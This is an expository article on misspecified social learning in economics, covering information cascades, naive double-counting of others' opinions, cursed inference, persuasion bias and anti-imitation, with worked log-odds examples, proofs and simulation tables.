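# Misspecified social learning: double-counted opinions and wrong models of other people

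## Learning from what other people do, and what it means to have the wrong model

Social learning means updating beliefs by watching what other people do or hearing what they say. Diners prefer the restaurant with more customers, patients ask for the drug that others take, and investors copy a friend's portfolio. Economists have modelled this process formally since 1992. Observing others can pool scattered information efficiently. However, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a 2024 review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, notes that it can also lead to inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour, and that in some cases learning stops altogether.

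The early theory of social learning assumed that each observer knows how much the others knew, whom they had watched and what they wanted, and so interprets their choices correctly. In misspecified social learning, this assumption fails. The observer still has real evidence and reasons by the rules of probability, but she is wrong about how the evidence came about.

### A row of diners

The standard example comes from Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (1992), which credits it to an anonymous referee. A hundred people arrive one after another and choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better and a 49 percent chance that B is. Each person also has one piece of private evidence, equally reliable for everyone, that favours one restaurant but may be misleading. She sees the choices of those ahead of her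 but not their evidence. Ninety-nine people have evidence for B, and the one person with evidence for A happens to arrive first.

The state is the unknown fact that everyone is trying to learn, here which restaurant is better. A person's private signal is the evidence that only she holds, and her action is what others see her do. The reasoning is easiest to follow in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of two hypotheses, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. If each signal is right two times in three, a signal for A is twice as likely when A is better as when B is better, so it adds log 2, about 0.69, to the log odds in favour of A. A signal for B subtracts the same amount. The prior of 51 to 49 contributes about 0.04.

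The first diner's total is 0.04 + 0.69, which is above zero, so the first diner goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a signal for A. She adds 0.69 for that signal and subtracts 0.69 for her own, which leaves the 0.04 from the prior, so she goes to A despite her own signal. The third diner realises that the second would have gone to A whatever her signal was, so she learns nothing from that choice. She is in the same position as the second diner and also goes to A, as does everyone after her. All hundred people eat at A, although someone who could see all hundred signals would put the odds in favour of B at about $3 \times 10^{29}$ to 1.

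A run like this, in which everyone from some point on takes the same action, is called a herd. Nobody in it has made a mistake. In Banerjee's account, the second diner harms those behind her by setting her own signal aside, because they then learn nothing new from her choice. If she had followed her signal, the third diner would have gone to B, and so would everybody else. People who did not yet know their places in the queue might therefore agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone's choice.

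A herd's effect on beliefs is separate from its effect on behaviour. The public belief is the belief a newcomer would form from the observed actions, before using her own signal. In Banerjee's queue, it reaches about 68 percent for A after the first choice and stays there, because only the first choice reveals a signal.

Eyster and Rabin (2010) begin with a slightly different queue, in which neither restaurant has a head start and a diner whose evidence balances exactly follows her own signal. This makes the second choice informative too. If the first diner chose A and the second has a signal for B, her evidence balances and she goes to B, so a second A reveals a second signal for A. After two As, the public log odds are 2 log 2 in favour of A. A third diner with a signal for B still has log 2 in favour of A, so she would choose A whatever her signal, and her choice reveals nothing. The same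 happens whenever one restaurant gets two choices ahead. A hundred choices of A in a row therefore provide only as much evidence as two signals, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 percent. A newcomer who sees 98 people at A and 2 at B should be no more confident in A than one who sees 4 at A and 2 at B.

An observer who treated each of the hundred people as an independent witness (called naive inference) would arrive at odds of $2^{100}$ to 1. Both observers would pick the same restaurant and differ only in their confidence, so watching where they eat would not reveal which kind of observer each one is.

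The correct observer's 80 percent belief is also accurate. Two signals in a row are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9, and if they disagree the count starts again. So the herd forms at the wrong restaurant one time in five, as a public belief of 80 percent implies.

### How often a correct observer is confident and wrong

That match between confidence and accuracy is not peculiar to restaurants. Take any question with two possible states, and an observer who updates by Bayes' rule with a correct model of how her evidence arises. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability she gives to the state that is in fact false. Eyster and Rabin show that the chance of her ever holding, at a given moment, a belief of at least $q$ in that false state obeys

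$$\Pr(\text{belief in the false state} \ge q) \;\le\; \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The proof takes a few lines. Call the two states F (false) and T (true), and let $E$ be the event that the observer's information brings her to a belief of at least $q$ in F. Since she is at least that confident in every case that makes up $E$, the probability of F given $E$ is also at least $q$. By Bayes' rule,

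$$\frac{\pi \Pr(E \mid F)}{\pi \Pr(E \mid F) + (1-\pi)\Pr(E \mid T)} \ge q .$$

Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\Pr(E \mid T)}{\Pr(E \mid F)} \le \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

The denominator on the left is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so $\Pr(E \mid T)$ is no larger than the right-hand side. The right-hand side is therefore an upper bound on the chance of reaching this confidence in F when T is true.

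With equal priors, the bound is 1/99, about 1 percent, when $q$ is 99 percent, and 1/9 when $q$ is 90 percent. The bound is higher for an observer who starts out favoring the false state. Someone initially 90 percent sure of it can end up 99 percent sure with a probability as high as 1/11. In the queue with equal priors, the bound for 80 percent confidence is 25 percent, and the actual frequency is 20 percent.

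The argument concerns only how a single person weighs evidence, so it applies to every two-state model of social learning in which people have the right model. It doesn't depend on queues, the number of actions open to people or how much of the past they can see. It rules out errors that are both common and confident, but errors can be one or the other. If each diner's signal were right only 51 percent of the time, for example, the herd would form at the wrong restaurant about 48 percent of the time, but the public belief that this restaurant was the better one would be only 52 percent.

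To last, a herd must withstand the strongest private signals anyone receives. Suppose that, very rarely, someone receives a signal that would on its own make her 95 percent sure the herd is wrong. If the public belief in the herd's choice is below 95 percent, such a person will eventually come along and break the herd. Only herds with a stronger public belief survive, so the bound caps the chance of a lasting herd on the wrong one of two options at about 5 percent. If people choose among four graded actions instead of two, Eyster and Rabin's formula lowers the cap to roughly 1 percent.

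Observers with a correct model of other people eventually learn the truth if arbitrarily strong signals sometimes occur, or if people can choose from a range of actions fine enough that each action reveals exactly what the person taking it believes. In Ho Lee proved the result about actions in 1993, and Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved the one about signals in 2000.

The bound limits only beliefs. People also crowd together because they enjoy company, or because an employee looks safer doing what other employees do, and Banerjee distinguishes both explanations from his own. A single famous error does not refute the theory either, because across a thousand separate questions with equal priors, an observer with the correct model could still be 99 percent sure of the wrong answer to about ten. But Eyster and Rabin conclude that the theory of fully rational herds cannot readily explain a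 community that often ends up sure of falsehoods. In such a community, some step in the derivation of the bound must fail.

### What makes a model of other people wrong

The proof can fail where it uses Bayes' rule. The observer needs the probability of her evidence under each hypothesis, and the proof assumes she uses the actual probabilities. In the queue with equal priors, two misleading signals at the start are enough to produce a hundred identical choices of the worse restaurant, and this happens one time in nine. If she thinks such a run is extremely unlikely, the inequality no longer applies to her.

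A learner has a misspecified model when she is wrong about how the actions or signals she observes arise. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, define this precisely for social learning. Each person has a view of how signals are distributed in each state, and a view of what kinds of people there are: what they prefer, how they interpret signals, and whether they learn from others at all. The person's model is misspecified if either view is wrong. A diner may therefore understand her own evidence perfectly and still go wrong because she is mistaken about the people in front of her.

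A person can have a wrong belief and still have a correct model, as did the diners who went to A with 68 percent confidence. Someone who has never eaten at B may also underrate it for life with a correct model, because she never gets the data that would change her mind. A misspecified learner misinterprets the data she does get. In the restaurant case, she may consider it possible that B is better, but she is wrong about how likely A would be to fill up if it were.

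*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives two reasons people have wrong models, and the mathematics is the same for both. One is systematic bias, such as overconfidence or a habit of ignoring correlations. The other is deliberate simplification, when the real situation is too complicated to represent and a person knowingly uses a cruder model.

The same mathematics also describes two quite different states of mind, and here the interpretation matters more. A person may falsely believe that the diners ahead of her paid no attention to one another. Or she may know that they could see the queue but not think about what they inferred from it. Eyster and Rabin define a naive observer as someone who acts as if each predecessor had followed only their own signal. They are firm that they mean inattention, and they consider the false belief psychologically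 unlikely, though their formulas fit it equally well.

Inattention and a false belief about other people would probably differ in practice, even though the formulas treat them alike. A questionnaire that asked whether the tenth diner had seen the first nine would reveal the false belief, but an inattentive person would answer correctly and still count all ten diners as independent. Correct answers to such questions therefore don't show that people use what they know when they form their beliefs. A reminder at the right moment might correct inattention, but it would do little for someone who had considered the matter and reached the wrong view.

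### Where beliefs end up

Over a long run of observations, a group in which some or all members have wrong models can end up in one of four conditions. The definitions are Bohren and Hauser's, for a question with two possible states:

- Correct learning: beliefs settle on the true state, with certainty in the limit.
- Incorrect learning: beliefs settle, equally firmly, on the false state.
- Cyclical learning: beliefs never settle.
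- Entrenched disagreement: people who see the same history become certain of different states.

These outcomes can mix, for instance when one kind of person settles and another does not. The same group may also be able to reach more than one of them, depending on chance in the early signals. If everyone has a correct model, correct learning is the only possible outcome in Bohren and Hauser's setting. The list leaves out Banerjee's queue, where beliefs stop at 68 percent, because Bohren and Hauser assume that some people always act on their own signals alone, so actions keep carrying information.

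What decides among the four is how well each hypothesis fits the observations, as seen through the learner's model. Esponda and Pouzo illustrate the principle with a coin. The coin is fair, but the learner considers only four possibilities for the chance of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. None of them is right. As the flips accumulate, her belief settles on 0.6. To see why, compare it with 0.3, the next best. Each head adds log 2, or 0.69, to the log odds of 0.6 against 0.3, and each tail takes away 0.56. Since heads and tails are equally frequent, the log odds rise by about 0.07 per flip on average. That is a small drift, but it never stops. After a thousand flips the average total is about 67, which corresponds to odds near $10^{29}$ to 1, and the learner is all but certain of something false. More data makes her more certain. (The measure of misfit that statisticians use for this comparison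 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.)

If a learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as possible probabilities of heads, both fit a fair coin equally badly. Each head moves the log odds by log 3 in one direction and each tail moves them back by the same amount, so they have no drift. Esponda and Pouzo show that the learner swings forever between near certainty in one value and near certainty in the other.

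One objection is that she should notice her error, since six hundred heads in a thousand flips is far from the five hundred or so that she sees. The standard theory rules this out by assuming that the learner never doubts her set of hypotheses, and Esponda and Pouzo list the question of when people give up their models as an open problem. There are partial answers to the objection. The naive observers in Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022), *Naive Social Learning, Mislearning, and Unlearning*, attribute any mismatch between what they expected and what they see to chance. A person whose error is inattention has no alternative account of other people in mind to compare with her own. The objection still has force when the mismatch is large and the learner keeps records, and results about what happens in the limit are most suspect in those cases.

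In social learning, unlike with the coin, the state that fits best can change as beliefs change. The coin falls the same way whatever the learner thinks, but what a newcomer sees other people do depends on what those people already believe. Certainty in a state can last only if, once people are nearly sure of it, their behaviour, interpreted with the wrong model, still fits that state better than the other. In Bohren and Hauser's two-state setting with a single kind of learner, incorrect learning is possible exactly when the false state meets this condition. When neither state meets it, beliefs cycle, because they move away from certainty in either state as they approach it. With two kinds of learner, each kind interprets the same behaviour with its own wrong model, so the two kinds may find that different states fit best.

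## Redundancy neglect: counting every predecessor as an independent witness

Redundancy neglect means failing to discount information that several observed people took from the same earlier source. The extreme case is naive inference, in which an observer treats every action as if it reflected only that person's own signal.

Naive and correct diners in the restaurant queue make the same choices, so Eyster and Rabin study a setting where people can see how confident others are. Two states are equally likely at the start. People act in sequence, and each sees all earlier actions and receives one private signal, which can be anywhere from worthless to practically conclusive. Each person chooses a number between 0 and 1 and does best by choosing the probability she gives to one particular state, so her action reveals her belief. Because signals vary this much and actions reveal beliefs exactly,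 correct observers always learn the true state.

### How the early signals multiply

Let $x_t$ be the log odds of mover $t$'s private signal and $y_t$ the log odds she announces. The first mover has only her signal, so $y_1 = x_1$. The second mover correctly takes the first announcement as a report of the first signal and adds her own, so $y_2 = x_1 + x_2$.

The third mover is the first to make a mistake. The second announcement already contains both signals, so a correct third mover would add her own signal to that announcement and ignore the first one. The naive third mover thinks she has heard from two independent witnesses, and adds up both announcements:

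$$y_3 = y_1 + y_2 + x_3 = x_1 + (x_1 + x_2) + x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 .$$

She counts the first signal twice, once through each predecessor. The fourth mover adds up three announcements:

$$y_4 = x_1 + (x_1 + x_2) + (2x_1 + x_2 + x_3) + x_4 = 4x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + x_4 .$$

The general rule follows from the public log odds, $P_t$, which for a naive observer are the sum of all announcements before mover $t$. Mover $t$ announces $P_t + x_t$. The next observer adds this to the $P_t$ she already has, so $P_{t+1} = 2P_t + x_t$. Every step doubles the weight of everything that came before, which gives

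$$y_t = x_t + \sum_{\tau < t} 2^{\,t-1-\tau}\, x_\tau .$$

For the third mover and everyone after, the first signal gets exactly half of the total weight and the second gets a quarter. All later signals share the remaining quarter, however many there are. A correct observer weights every signal equally.

Suppose the first two signals point the wrong way at 2 to 1, and every later signal points the right way at 2 to 1. In base-2 logarithms, with positive numbers favouring the truth, each of the first two signals counts as −1 and each later signal as +1.

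| Mover | Own signal | Naive announcement | Correct announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −4 | 0 |
| 5 | +1 | −8 | +1 |
| 10 | +1 | −256 | +6 |

The naive fourth mover, for instance, adds −1, −2 and −2 to her own +1 and announces −4, or odds of 16 to 1 for the falsehood. By the tenth mover, eight of the ten signals favour the truth, and a correct observer gives it odds of 64 to 1. The naive tenth mover gives odds of $2^{256}$ to 1 (about $10^{77}$ to 1) against the truth.

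Stronger later evidence does not easily repair this. If every signal from the third on had favoured the truth at 8 to 1 instead of 2 to 1, every naive mover from the third on would have announced exactly even odds. A tenth mover who reasoned correctly from the same signals would have given the truth odds of about four million to 1.

### How often naive crowds become sure of a falsehood

In that example, the early signals were unlucky and the later ones were all weak. But a false run can last forever even though signals of any strength occur in this setting. Eyster and Rabin prove that, under their assumptions and for any distribution of signals, there is some chance that every mover in an endless sequence stays above any given level of confidence in the false state. With observers who interpreted their predecessors correctly, a rare strong signal would eventually break the run.

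Let positive log odds favour the falsehood, and fix a level $R$. Suppose the first signal is misleading enough that the public log odds before the second mover are at least $3R$, and that no later mover $t$ ever gets a signal against the falsehood as strong as $tR$. By the doubling rule, the public log odds before the third mover are then more than $2 \times 3R - 2R = 4R$, and those before the fourth are more than $2 \times 4R - 3R = 5R$. In general, they are at least $(t+1)R$ before mover $t$. Her own signal takes away less than $tR$, so she announces more than $R$. The chance of a signal as strong as $tR$ falls at least as fast as $1/t^2$, and the sum of $1/t^2$ over all $t$ is finite, so the chance that no such signal ever arrives is above zero.

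Eyster and Rabin also show that naive beliefs always converge to certainty, whether right or wrong. Which way they converge depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the signals, in which the first has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. All the signals after the tenth together have less than a thousandth of the total weight.

Eyster and Rabin ran a simulation to find out how often the result is false. In it, a signal that points to the truth with 90 percent confidence is nine times as likely as one that points equally strongly to the falsehood, and similarly for other strengths. A person with only her own signal leans the wrong way one time in four. The table shows how often people at various places in the sequence were at least 95 percent sure of the falsehood, or more than 95 percent sure of the truth.

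| Mover | Correct: sure of the falsehood | Naive: sure of the falsehood | Correct: sure of the truth | Naive: sure of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.2% | 48.7% | 59.7% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 7.4% | 72.3% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11.2% | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The naive crowd ends up certain of the falsehood about 11 percent of the time. For correct observers with equal priors, the chance of being at least 95 percent sure of the false state is at most 1/19, or about 5.3 percent, and naive observers exceed that bound by the fifth position. The failure is moderate in one respect, since the crowd still leans the right way more often than a lone person would. Early in the sequence, naive observers are even more likely than correct ones to be sure of the truth, because they become sure faster, whether right or wrong. But as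 more people move, confident error becomes rarer among correct observers, while among naive observers it levels off at about 11 percent.

The 11 percent figure is specific to this distribution of signals. Eyster and Rabin say it is easy to construct examples in which the crowd becomes certain of the falsehood 49 percent of the time.

### What naive beliefs look like from outside

A correct observer cannot predict which way her belief will move next. If she expected the next announcement to make her more confident, she would have reason to be more confident already. But a naive observer's belief moves predictably away from one half, towards the state she already favours.

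Suppose the first mover announces odds of 2 to 1 for state A, and the second mover's signal is equally strong but may favour A or B. The second mover announces 4 to 1 for A if her signal favours A, and even odds if it favours B. A correct newcomer adopts the second announcement, so her belief in A moves from 2/3 to either 4/5 or 1/2. The favourable case has probability 5/9, so her expected belief is still 2/3. A naive newcomer multiplies the odds in the two announcements, getting 8 to 1 in the favourable case and 2 to 1 in the unfavourable one, so her belief either rises to 8/9 or stays at 2/3. The second signal can't lower it, because the second announcement repeats the first mover's evidence, and the repeated evidence cancels a contrary signal of equal strength.

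An onlooker who knew that a crowd was naive could therefore predict its future opinion from its current one. She could also learn from a crowd whose confidence doesn't grow. Eyster and Rabin show that if naive movers stay moderately confident in a state for long enough, without anyone becoming nearly certain, that state is probably the false one.

Suppose the first five movers all announce probabilities between 90 and 99 percent, or odds between 9 to 1 and 99 to 1. The fourth mover has heard three announcements of at least 9 to 1, which she multiplies to get at least 729 to 1. She can end up at 99 to 1 or less only if her own signal was at least 7 to 1 against. The fifth mover has heard four such announcements, which multiply to at least 6,561 to 1, so he needs a signal of at least 66 to 1 against. An onlooker who works out all five signals from the announcements finds that the combined evidence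 is more than 5,000 to 1 against the state that all five people favour. Such runs are very rare, and the inference depends on knowing that the movers are fully naive. If correct observers made the same five announcements, an onlooker should adopt the last figure.

### When watching others does harm

Seeing what others do cannot make an observer who reasons correctly worse off on average, because she could always ignore it, but it can make a naive observer worse off. Eyster and Rabin compare the losses under different penalties for being wrong. If the penalty is the squared distance between the announcement and the truth, the naive crowd loses about 1/9 in the long run, because it is completely wrong one time in nine. Someone who uses only her own signal loses 1/6 on average in the simulated case, so the naive observer still gains by watching.

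If the penalty is the fourth power of the distance, large errors are penalized relatively more, so people choose more cautious numbers. Those numbers still reveal their beliefs, so the crowd goes wrong as often as before and its long-run loss is again about 1/9. A person who knows nothing and always says one half loses only 1/16, so the naive observer would be better off if she had never seen anyone else's choice.

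The harm is clearer when the same people keep learning. In Eyster and Rabin's model, three players take turns forever, and each gets a fresh signal on every turn. Any of them could become certain of the truth by ignoring the other two. If all three are naive, there is a positive chance that they all become certain of something false.

A naive player in this rotation adds her own signals so far to the latest announcement of each of the other two, assuming that each announcement reflects only that person's own signals. She remembers her own earlier announcements and does not count them again, so the repetition is slower than in the queue. The weight of a signal eventually grows by a factor of about 1.618 (the golden ratio) per move instead of 2. With the same draw as before, the first two signals mislead at 2 to 1 and all the others are right at 2 to 1. When player A takes the tenth move, her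 own four signals favour the truth at 4 to 1, but she announces odds of $2^{48}$ to 1 against it. Her private evidence grows by only one signal per turn while the weight of the early errors grows exponentially, so her own signals never outweigh them.

### What the result depends on

Most of these effects come from seeing the same information through several people. *Rational and Naive Herding* (Eyster and Rabin, 2009), an earlier version of the same work, examines what happens if each person sees only the person just before her. Naive and correct observers then behave identically. The naive observer still believes that the announcement reflects one signal when it reflects all the signals so far, but she takes the right number from it and sees no other announcement that repeats the same information. If each person sees two predecessors, double counting returns, and with it the chance that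 people become certain of the falsehood. So seeing less of the past can make a naive crowd more accurate.

More independent evidence at the start also helps. When two people move at once in each round, each signal gets three times the weight of a signal from the following round. Yet the simulated frequency of false certainty falls from 11 to 8 percent, because the opening round contains two signals instead of one. As the number of people in each round grows, the chance of error goes to zero. Knowing the order of moves makes no difference to naive observers, since they treat every action alike.

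In a mixed crowd, correct observers who know which of the others are naive eventually work out the truth, but their presence doesn't correct the naive ones, who keep adding up everything they see. Eyster and Rabin report similar results for a financial market in which prices adjust to each trade, and for restaurants where diners slightly dislike queuing. Correct diners learn which restaurant is better, because anyone who joins the longer queue reveals that she has a reason to, but naive diners may queue forever at the worse one.

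Eyster and Rabin describe the model as an unrealistic simplification. It leaves out the thought people do give to what others know, as well as other realistic mistakes. They expect some of its predictions to be importantly wrong and do not offer it as a close fit to existing data. Its advantage is having no free parameters, so it can be applied unchanged across settings. They also point out that many experiments used settings where naive and correct players do the same thing, so it is hard to tell from those experiments which kind of player the subjects were.

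In the 2009 version, they raise the objection that a learner with a wrong model should notice the mismatch, and it has force here. In the worked case, the ninth mover announces odds of $2^{128}$ to 1, and the tenth takes this for a single private signal. With the signals used in the simulation, the chance of one that strong is less than 1 in $10^{38}$ even if the falsehood were true. The odds are therefore hard to take literally. The objection is less damaging to the finding that naive crowds go wrong, because the direction is largely settled before the odds become absurd. By the fifth mover, two thirds of the false certainty in the simulation is already in place.

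### Similar errors

Cursed inference, which Eyster and Rabin first modelled in 2005, is the failure to connect what other people do with what they know. The usual example is a sealed-bid auction for something worth the same to everyone. A cursed bidder forgets that she wins only when the others have bid less, which suggests that their information was less favourable than hers, so she tends to overpay. In a queue, a fully cursed person learns nothing from her predecessors and follows her own signal. A partially cursed person gives some weight to the signal that an action reveals and the rest to what she would have believed about that signal without seeing the action.

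A person can be both cursed and naive, even though cursed people seem to make too little of others' choices and naive people too much. Cursedness makes her underweight other people's signals relative to her own, while naive inference makes her overweight the early signals among other people's relative to the later ones. If she is partially cursed, she can never become certain from watching others, but if she is also naive, she can become as confident of the false state as she ever could of the true one. For example, if cursedness limits her to 90 percent confidence, she may end up 90 percent sure of the false state. Eyster and Rabin therefore think that experimenters have paid too much attention to how people weigh their own signals against those of others. How people weigh others' signals against each other matters more for what a crowd believes in the long run.

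They also expect cursedness to be weaker in queues than in sealed-bid auctions, because a diner who watches someone choose A over B is almost forced to ask why, whereas a bidder has to imagine what each possible bid by the others would reveal.

Level-k reasoning is a theory of how many steps ahead people think. A level-0 player acts at random. A level-1 player assumes everybody else is at level 0, so she learns nothing from their actions and follows her own signal. A level-2 player assumes everybody else is at level 1, so she reads each action as that person's private signal. In the settings described here, this is exactly naive inference, so all the results above hold for a crowd of level-2 players. The two theories differ in other kinds of games and in their motivation. Level-k players hold a definite false belief about how others think, while Eyster and Rabin's naive players have not thought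 about it.

Persuasion bias is closer in spirit to naive inference. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, use the term for the failure to account for possible repetition in the information one receives. They study social networks in which the same few people keep exchanging opinions. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) formalises the bias with DeGroot's rule, in which each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of the opinions she hears, using the same weights every time.

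Suppose Ann, Bea and Cat each start with an equally reliable estimate of the same quantity. Bea talks to both of the others, who talk only to her, and each averages her own opinion equally with those she hears. After one round, Bea has the average of all three estimates, which is the best possible answer. But Bea's original estimate now makes up half of Ann's opinion and half of Cat's. In the second round Bea averages these opinions in as if they were new information, and the weight of her original estimate in her own opinion rises from 1/3 to 4/9. If they keep talking, all three settle on the same weighted average, in which Bea's estimate has weight 3/7 and each of the others has 2/7. Bea has more influence than the others although she knows no more than they do. DeMarzo and colleagues call a person's effect on the group's opinion social influence, and it depends on how well connected she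 is as well as on how accurate she is.

They also find that opinions on many separate issues end up on a single left-right spectrum. In the same trio, the gap between Ann's and Cat's opinions halves every round, while the gap between Bea's opinion and the average of theirs shrinks to a sixth of its size. After a few rounds, Bea is almost exactly midway between the other two on every issue where they started with different views, because of who talks to whom and not because of the issues themselves.

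In the queue, both persuasion bias and naive inference make diners more confident as the herd grows. They differ when people share public information. Suppose everybody in the queue has read the same newspaper review in favour of A and knows that the others have read it too. A naive diner who sees ten people choose A understands that the review can explain their choices, so she does not become more confident. Under persuasion bias, the repetition would make her more confident anyway. Eyster and Rabin suspect that people do tend to become more convinced of an option simply because more people choose it, and they acknowledge that their model does not capture this.

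### Why someone might reason this way

Eyster and Rabin attribute naive inference to limited attention. Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, give a more specific account of how this limit affects reasoning. They represent a situation as a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. A person who learns something updates her beliefs about the other variables one at a time, by passing the information along the arrows, and she may stop too early or leave out some paths.

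People seem to find it especially hard to reason from one cause of an event to another. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it. His choice depends on both the location of the prize and the contestant's pick. A contestant who thinks only about the link between the opened door and the prize concludes that the two remaining doors are equally good. Switching wins two times in three, but most subjects in experiments do not switch.

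Ellis and Spiegler apply the same idea to a chain of people who each guess the sum of all the signals drawn so far. The signals are independent numbers scattered around zero. Each person sees her predecessor's guess, a new signal of her own, and one signal that her predecessor also saw. Suppose player 10 hears a guess of 2, and the signal she shares with her predecessor was also 2. The nine earlier signals behind the guess must then sum to zero, so a correct player would add her own new signal to 2. A player who cannot reason from one cause to another ignores the shared signal when she interprets the guess. She spreads the 2 evenly over the ten signals behind it, and so estimates that the nine she has not seen sum to 1.8. Then she adds the shared signal, which brings her to 3.8 before she has considered her own.

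In general, player $t$ gives the shared signal a weight of $(2t-1)/t$ if all her predecessors have guessed correctly. This weight is 1.9 for player 10 and approaches 2 further along the chain. Ellis and Spiegler find that it also stays above 1 when everyone reasons this way.

This explains how someone can double-count a source even when she knows that the person she is watching shares it. It does not reproduce the runaway weights of the naive queue, because the overweighted signal here is a recent one, and player 10 gives the older signals a weight of only 0.9. The theory is also flexible, since the modeller decides which paths a person leaves out, although Ellis and Spiegler show that it has some testable implications.

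A more general result in the paper comes closer to Eyster and Rabin's account. Ellis and Spiegler consider a person who draws conclusions from facts she has observed, but not from her own inferences or suppositions. They prove that she must treat any two things she has not observed as independent, given what she has observed. They also cite experiments on auctions, voting, asset markets and public goods in which subjects choose better when they can see the other players' actions than when they have to imagine them. A diner in a queue sees the choices of those ahead of her, but she would have to imagine how the earlier choices looked to the person now in front of her.

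## Leaning against some of those one observes: how double counting is corrected

When people announce their beliefs one at a time and everyone hears everything, an observer who reasons correctly only has to add her own signal to the latest belief. This fails when two people have drawn on the same source without hearing each other, because neither belief then includes the other.

Eyster and Rabin (2014), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, work out what a correct observer should do in such cases. Take four people, Ida, Jon, Kay and Lea. Ida announces her view first. Jon and Kay both hear it, and each then announces a view without hearing the other's. Lea hears all three. As before, $x$ is the log odds of a private signal and $y$ the log odds that a person announces. The first three announcements are

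$$y_i = x_i, \qquad y_j = x_i + x_j, \qquad y_k = x_i + x_k .$$

Lea wants the sum of all four signals. If she adds Jon's view to Kay's, she gets both of their signals, but she also gets Ida's twice. So she subtracts Ida's view once:

$$y_l = y_j + y_k - y_i + x_l .$$

A naive Lea adds up everything she hears and gets $y_i + y_j + y_k + x_l = 3x_i + x_j + x_k + x_l$.

When Lea reasons correctly, she treats Ida in a way that Eyster and Rabin call anti-imitation. This means moving away from an observed person's view, with the other observations held fixed, because others have already absorbed that view. Lea does this because she has already received Ida's signal twice and wants to count it once, like everyone else's, not because she distrusts Ida.

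Suppose Ida announces +3 in base-2 log odds, or 8 to 1 for some hypothesis, and Jon and Kay each announce +1, or 2 to 1. Everyone Lea hears favours the hypothesis. But Jon and Kay started from Ida's 8 to 1 and came down to 2 to 1, so each must have had a signal of −2, or 4 to 1 against. The three signals add up to 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which is 2 to 1 against the hypothesis. A naive Lea would add the announcements instead and get 32 to 1 in favour. If a Lea who reasons correctly also has a weak signal of her own in favour, worth +0.5, she still ends up against the hypothesis, even though her own signal and everyone she has heard favour it. Eyster and Rabin call such a belief contrarian.

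Lea has to know who heard whom. If Jon and Kay had never heard Ida, the same three announcements would be independent, so the naive total of +5 would be correct and subtracting Ida's view would be a mistake.

### When anti-imitation is necessary

Eyster and Rabin's main results are for settings where announcements reveal beliefs exactly and each observer can work out everything relevant that the people she observes knew. Their 2013 draft proves that some correct observer there anti-imitates if and only if the pattern of observation contains a "shield", which is four people placed like Ida, Jon, Kay and Lea. Two of them have observed the same earlier person, directly or through others, but have not observed each other, and the last one directly observes the other three. Contrarian beliefs can arise only if there is a shield, and when there is one, they arise with some probability under mild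 conditions on the signals.

A queue in which everyone hears everyone ahead has no shield, because the later of any two people has heard the earlier. A shield appears if each person misses only the one immediately ahead of her, as a trader might miss a trade placed a moment before her own. The third person then hears the first, the fourth hears the first and second, and the sixth hears the first four. The sixth adds the views of the third and fourth, who have not heard each other, and subtracts the first person's view, which both have used. If the first person announced odds of 5 to 1 for a state, and the third and fourth each announced 2 to 1, the combined odds are $2 \times 2 / 5$, or 4 to 5. Without a signal of her own, the sixth person should therefore give the other state a probability of 5/9. Further down this queue, each person ignores about a third of her predecessors, imitates a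 third and anti-imitates a third.

The shared source can also be a public document. In the draft, a tourist sees locals queuing outside Café M and then reads that the local newspaper gave it the maximum three stars. She assumes that the locals read the paper. Suppose there are two locals, with views worth +2 each. Before reading the review, she assumed it was worth +1 and subtracted that to avoid counting it twice, so her total was 2 + 2 − 1 = +3. If the review turns out to be worth +3, her total falls to +1. The café looks worse to her after the good review, because the review now explains more of the queue.

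In all these cases, an observer counts a person's signal exactly once only if her weights on the views containing it add up to 1. Ida's signal, for example, reaches Lea through Ida, Jon and Kay, with weights −1, +1 and +1. Eyster and Rabin show that in their settings the weights are always whole numbers. So if a correct observer never uses a negative weight, that is, never anti-imitates, she must put a weight of 1 on one of the views containing a given signal and 0 on the rest. In effect, she follows one person among those with a shared source.

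That is the result in the 2013 draft. The abstract of the published *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* has a broader version that also covers observers who anti-imitate. In any set of interconnected people, a correct observer imitates at most one person on net, and each person has at most one imitator on net. Lea fits this version too, since she imitates two people and anti-imitates one.

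### Several people at a time

The negative weights get larger when more people act at once. Suppose four people announce their views at the same moment in each period, and each has heard everyone from all earlier periods. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the sums of the four announcements in periods 1 and 2, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ the sums of the signals. People in period 1 have only their signals, so $A_1 = S_1$. Each person in period 2 adds $A_1$ to her own signal, which gives

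$$A_2 = S_2 + 4A_1 .$$

A person in period 3 wants $S_1 + S_2$ plus her own signal $x_3$. She can get it from what she has heard:

$$y_3 = x_3 + (A_2 - 4A_1) + A_1 = x_3 + A_2 - 3A_1 .$$

So she puts a weight of −3 on each first-period announcement. The accounting rule gives the same weight, since each first-period signal also reaches her through four people in period 2, and −3 + 4 = 1.

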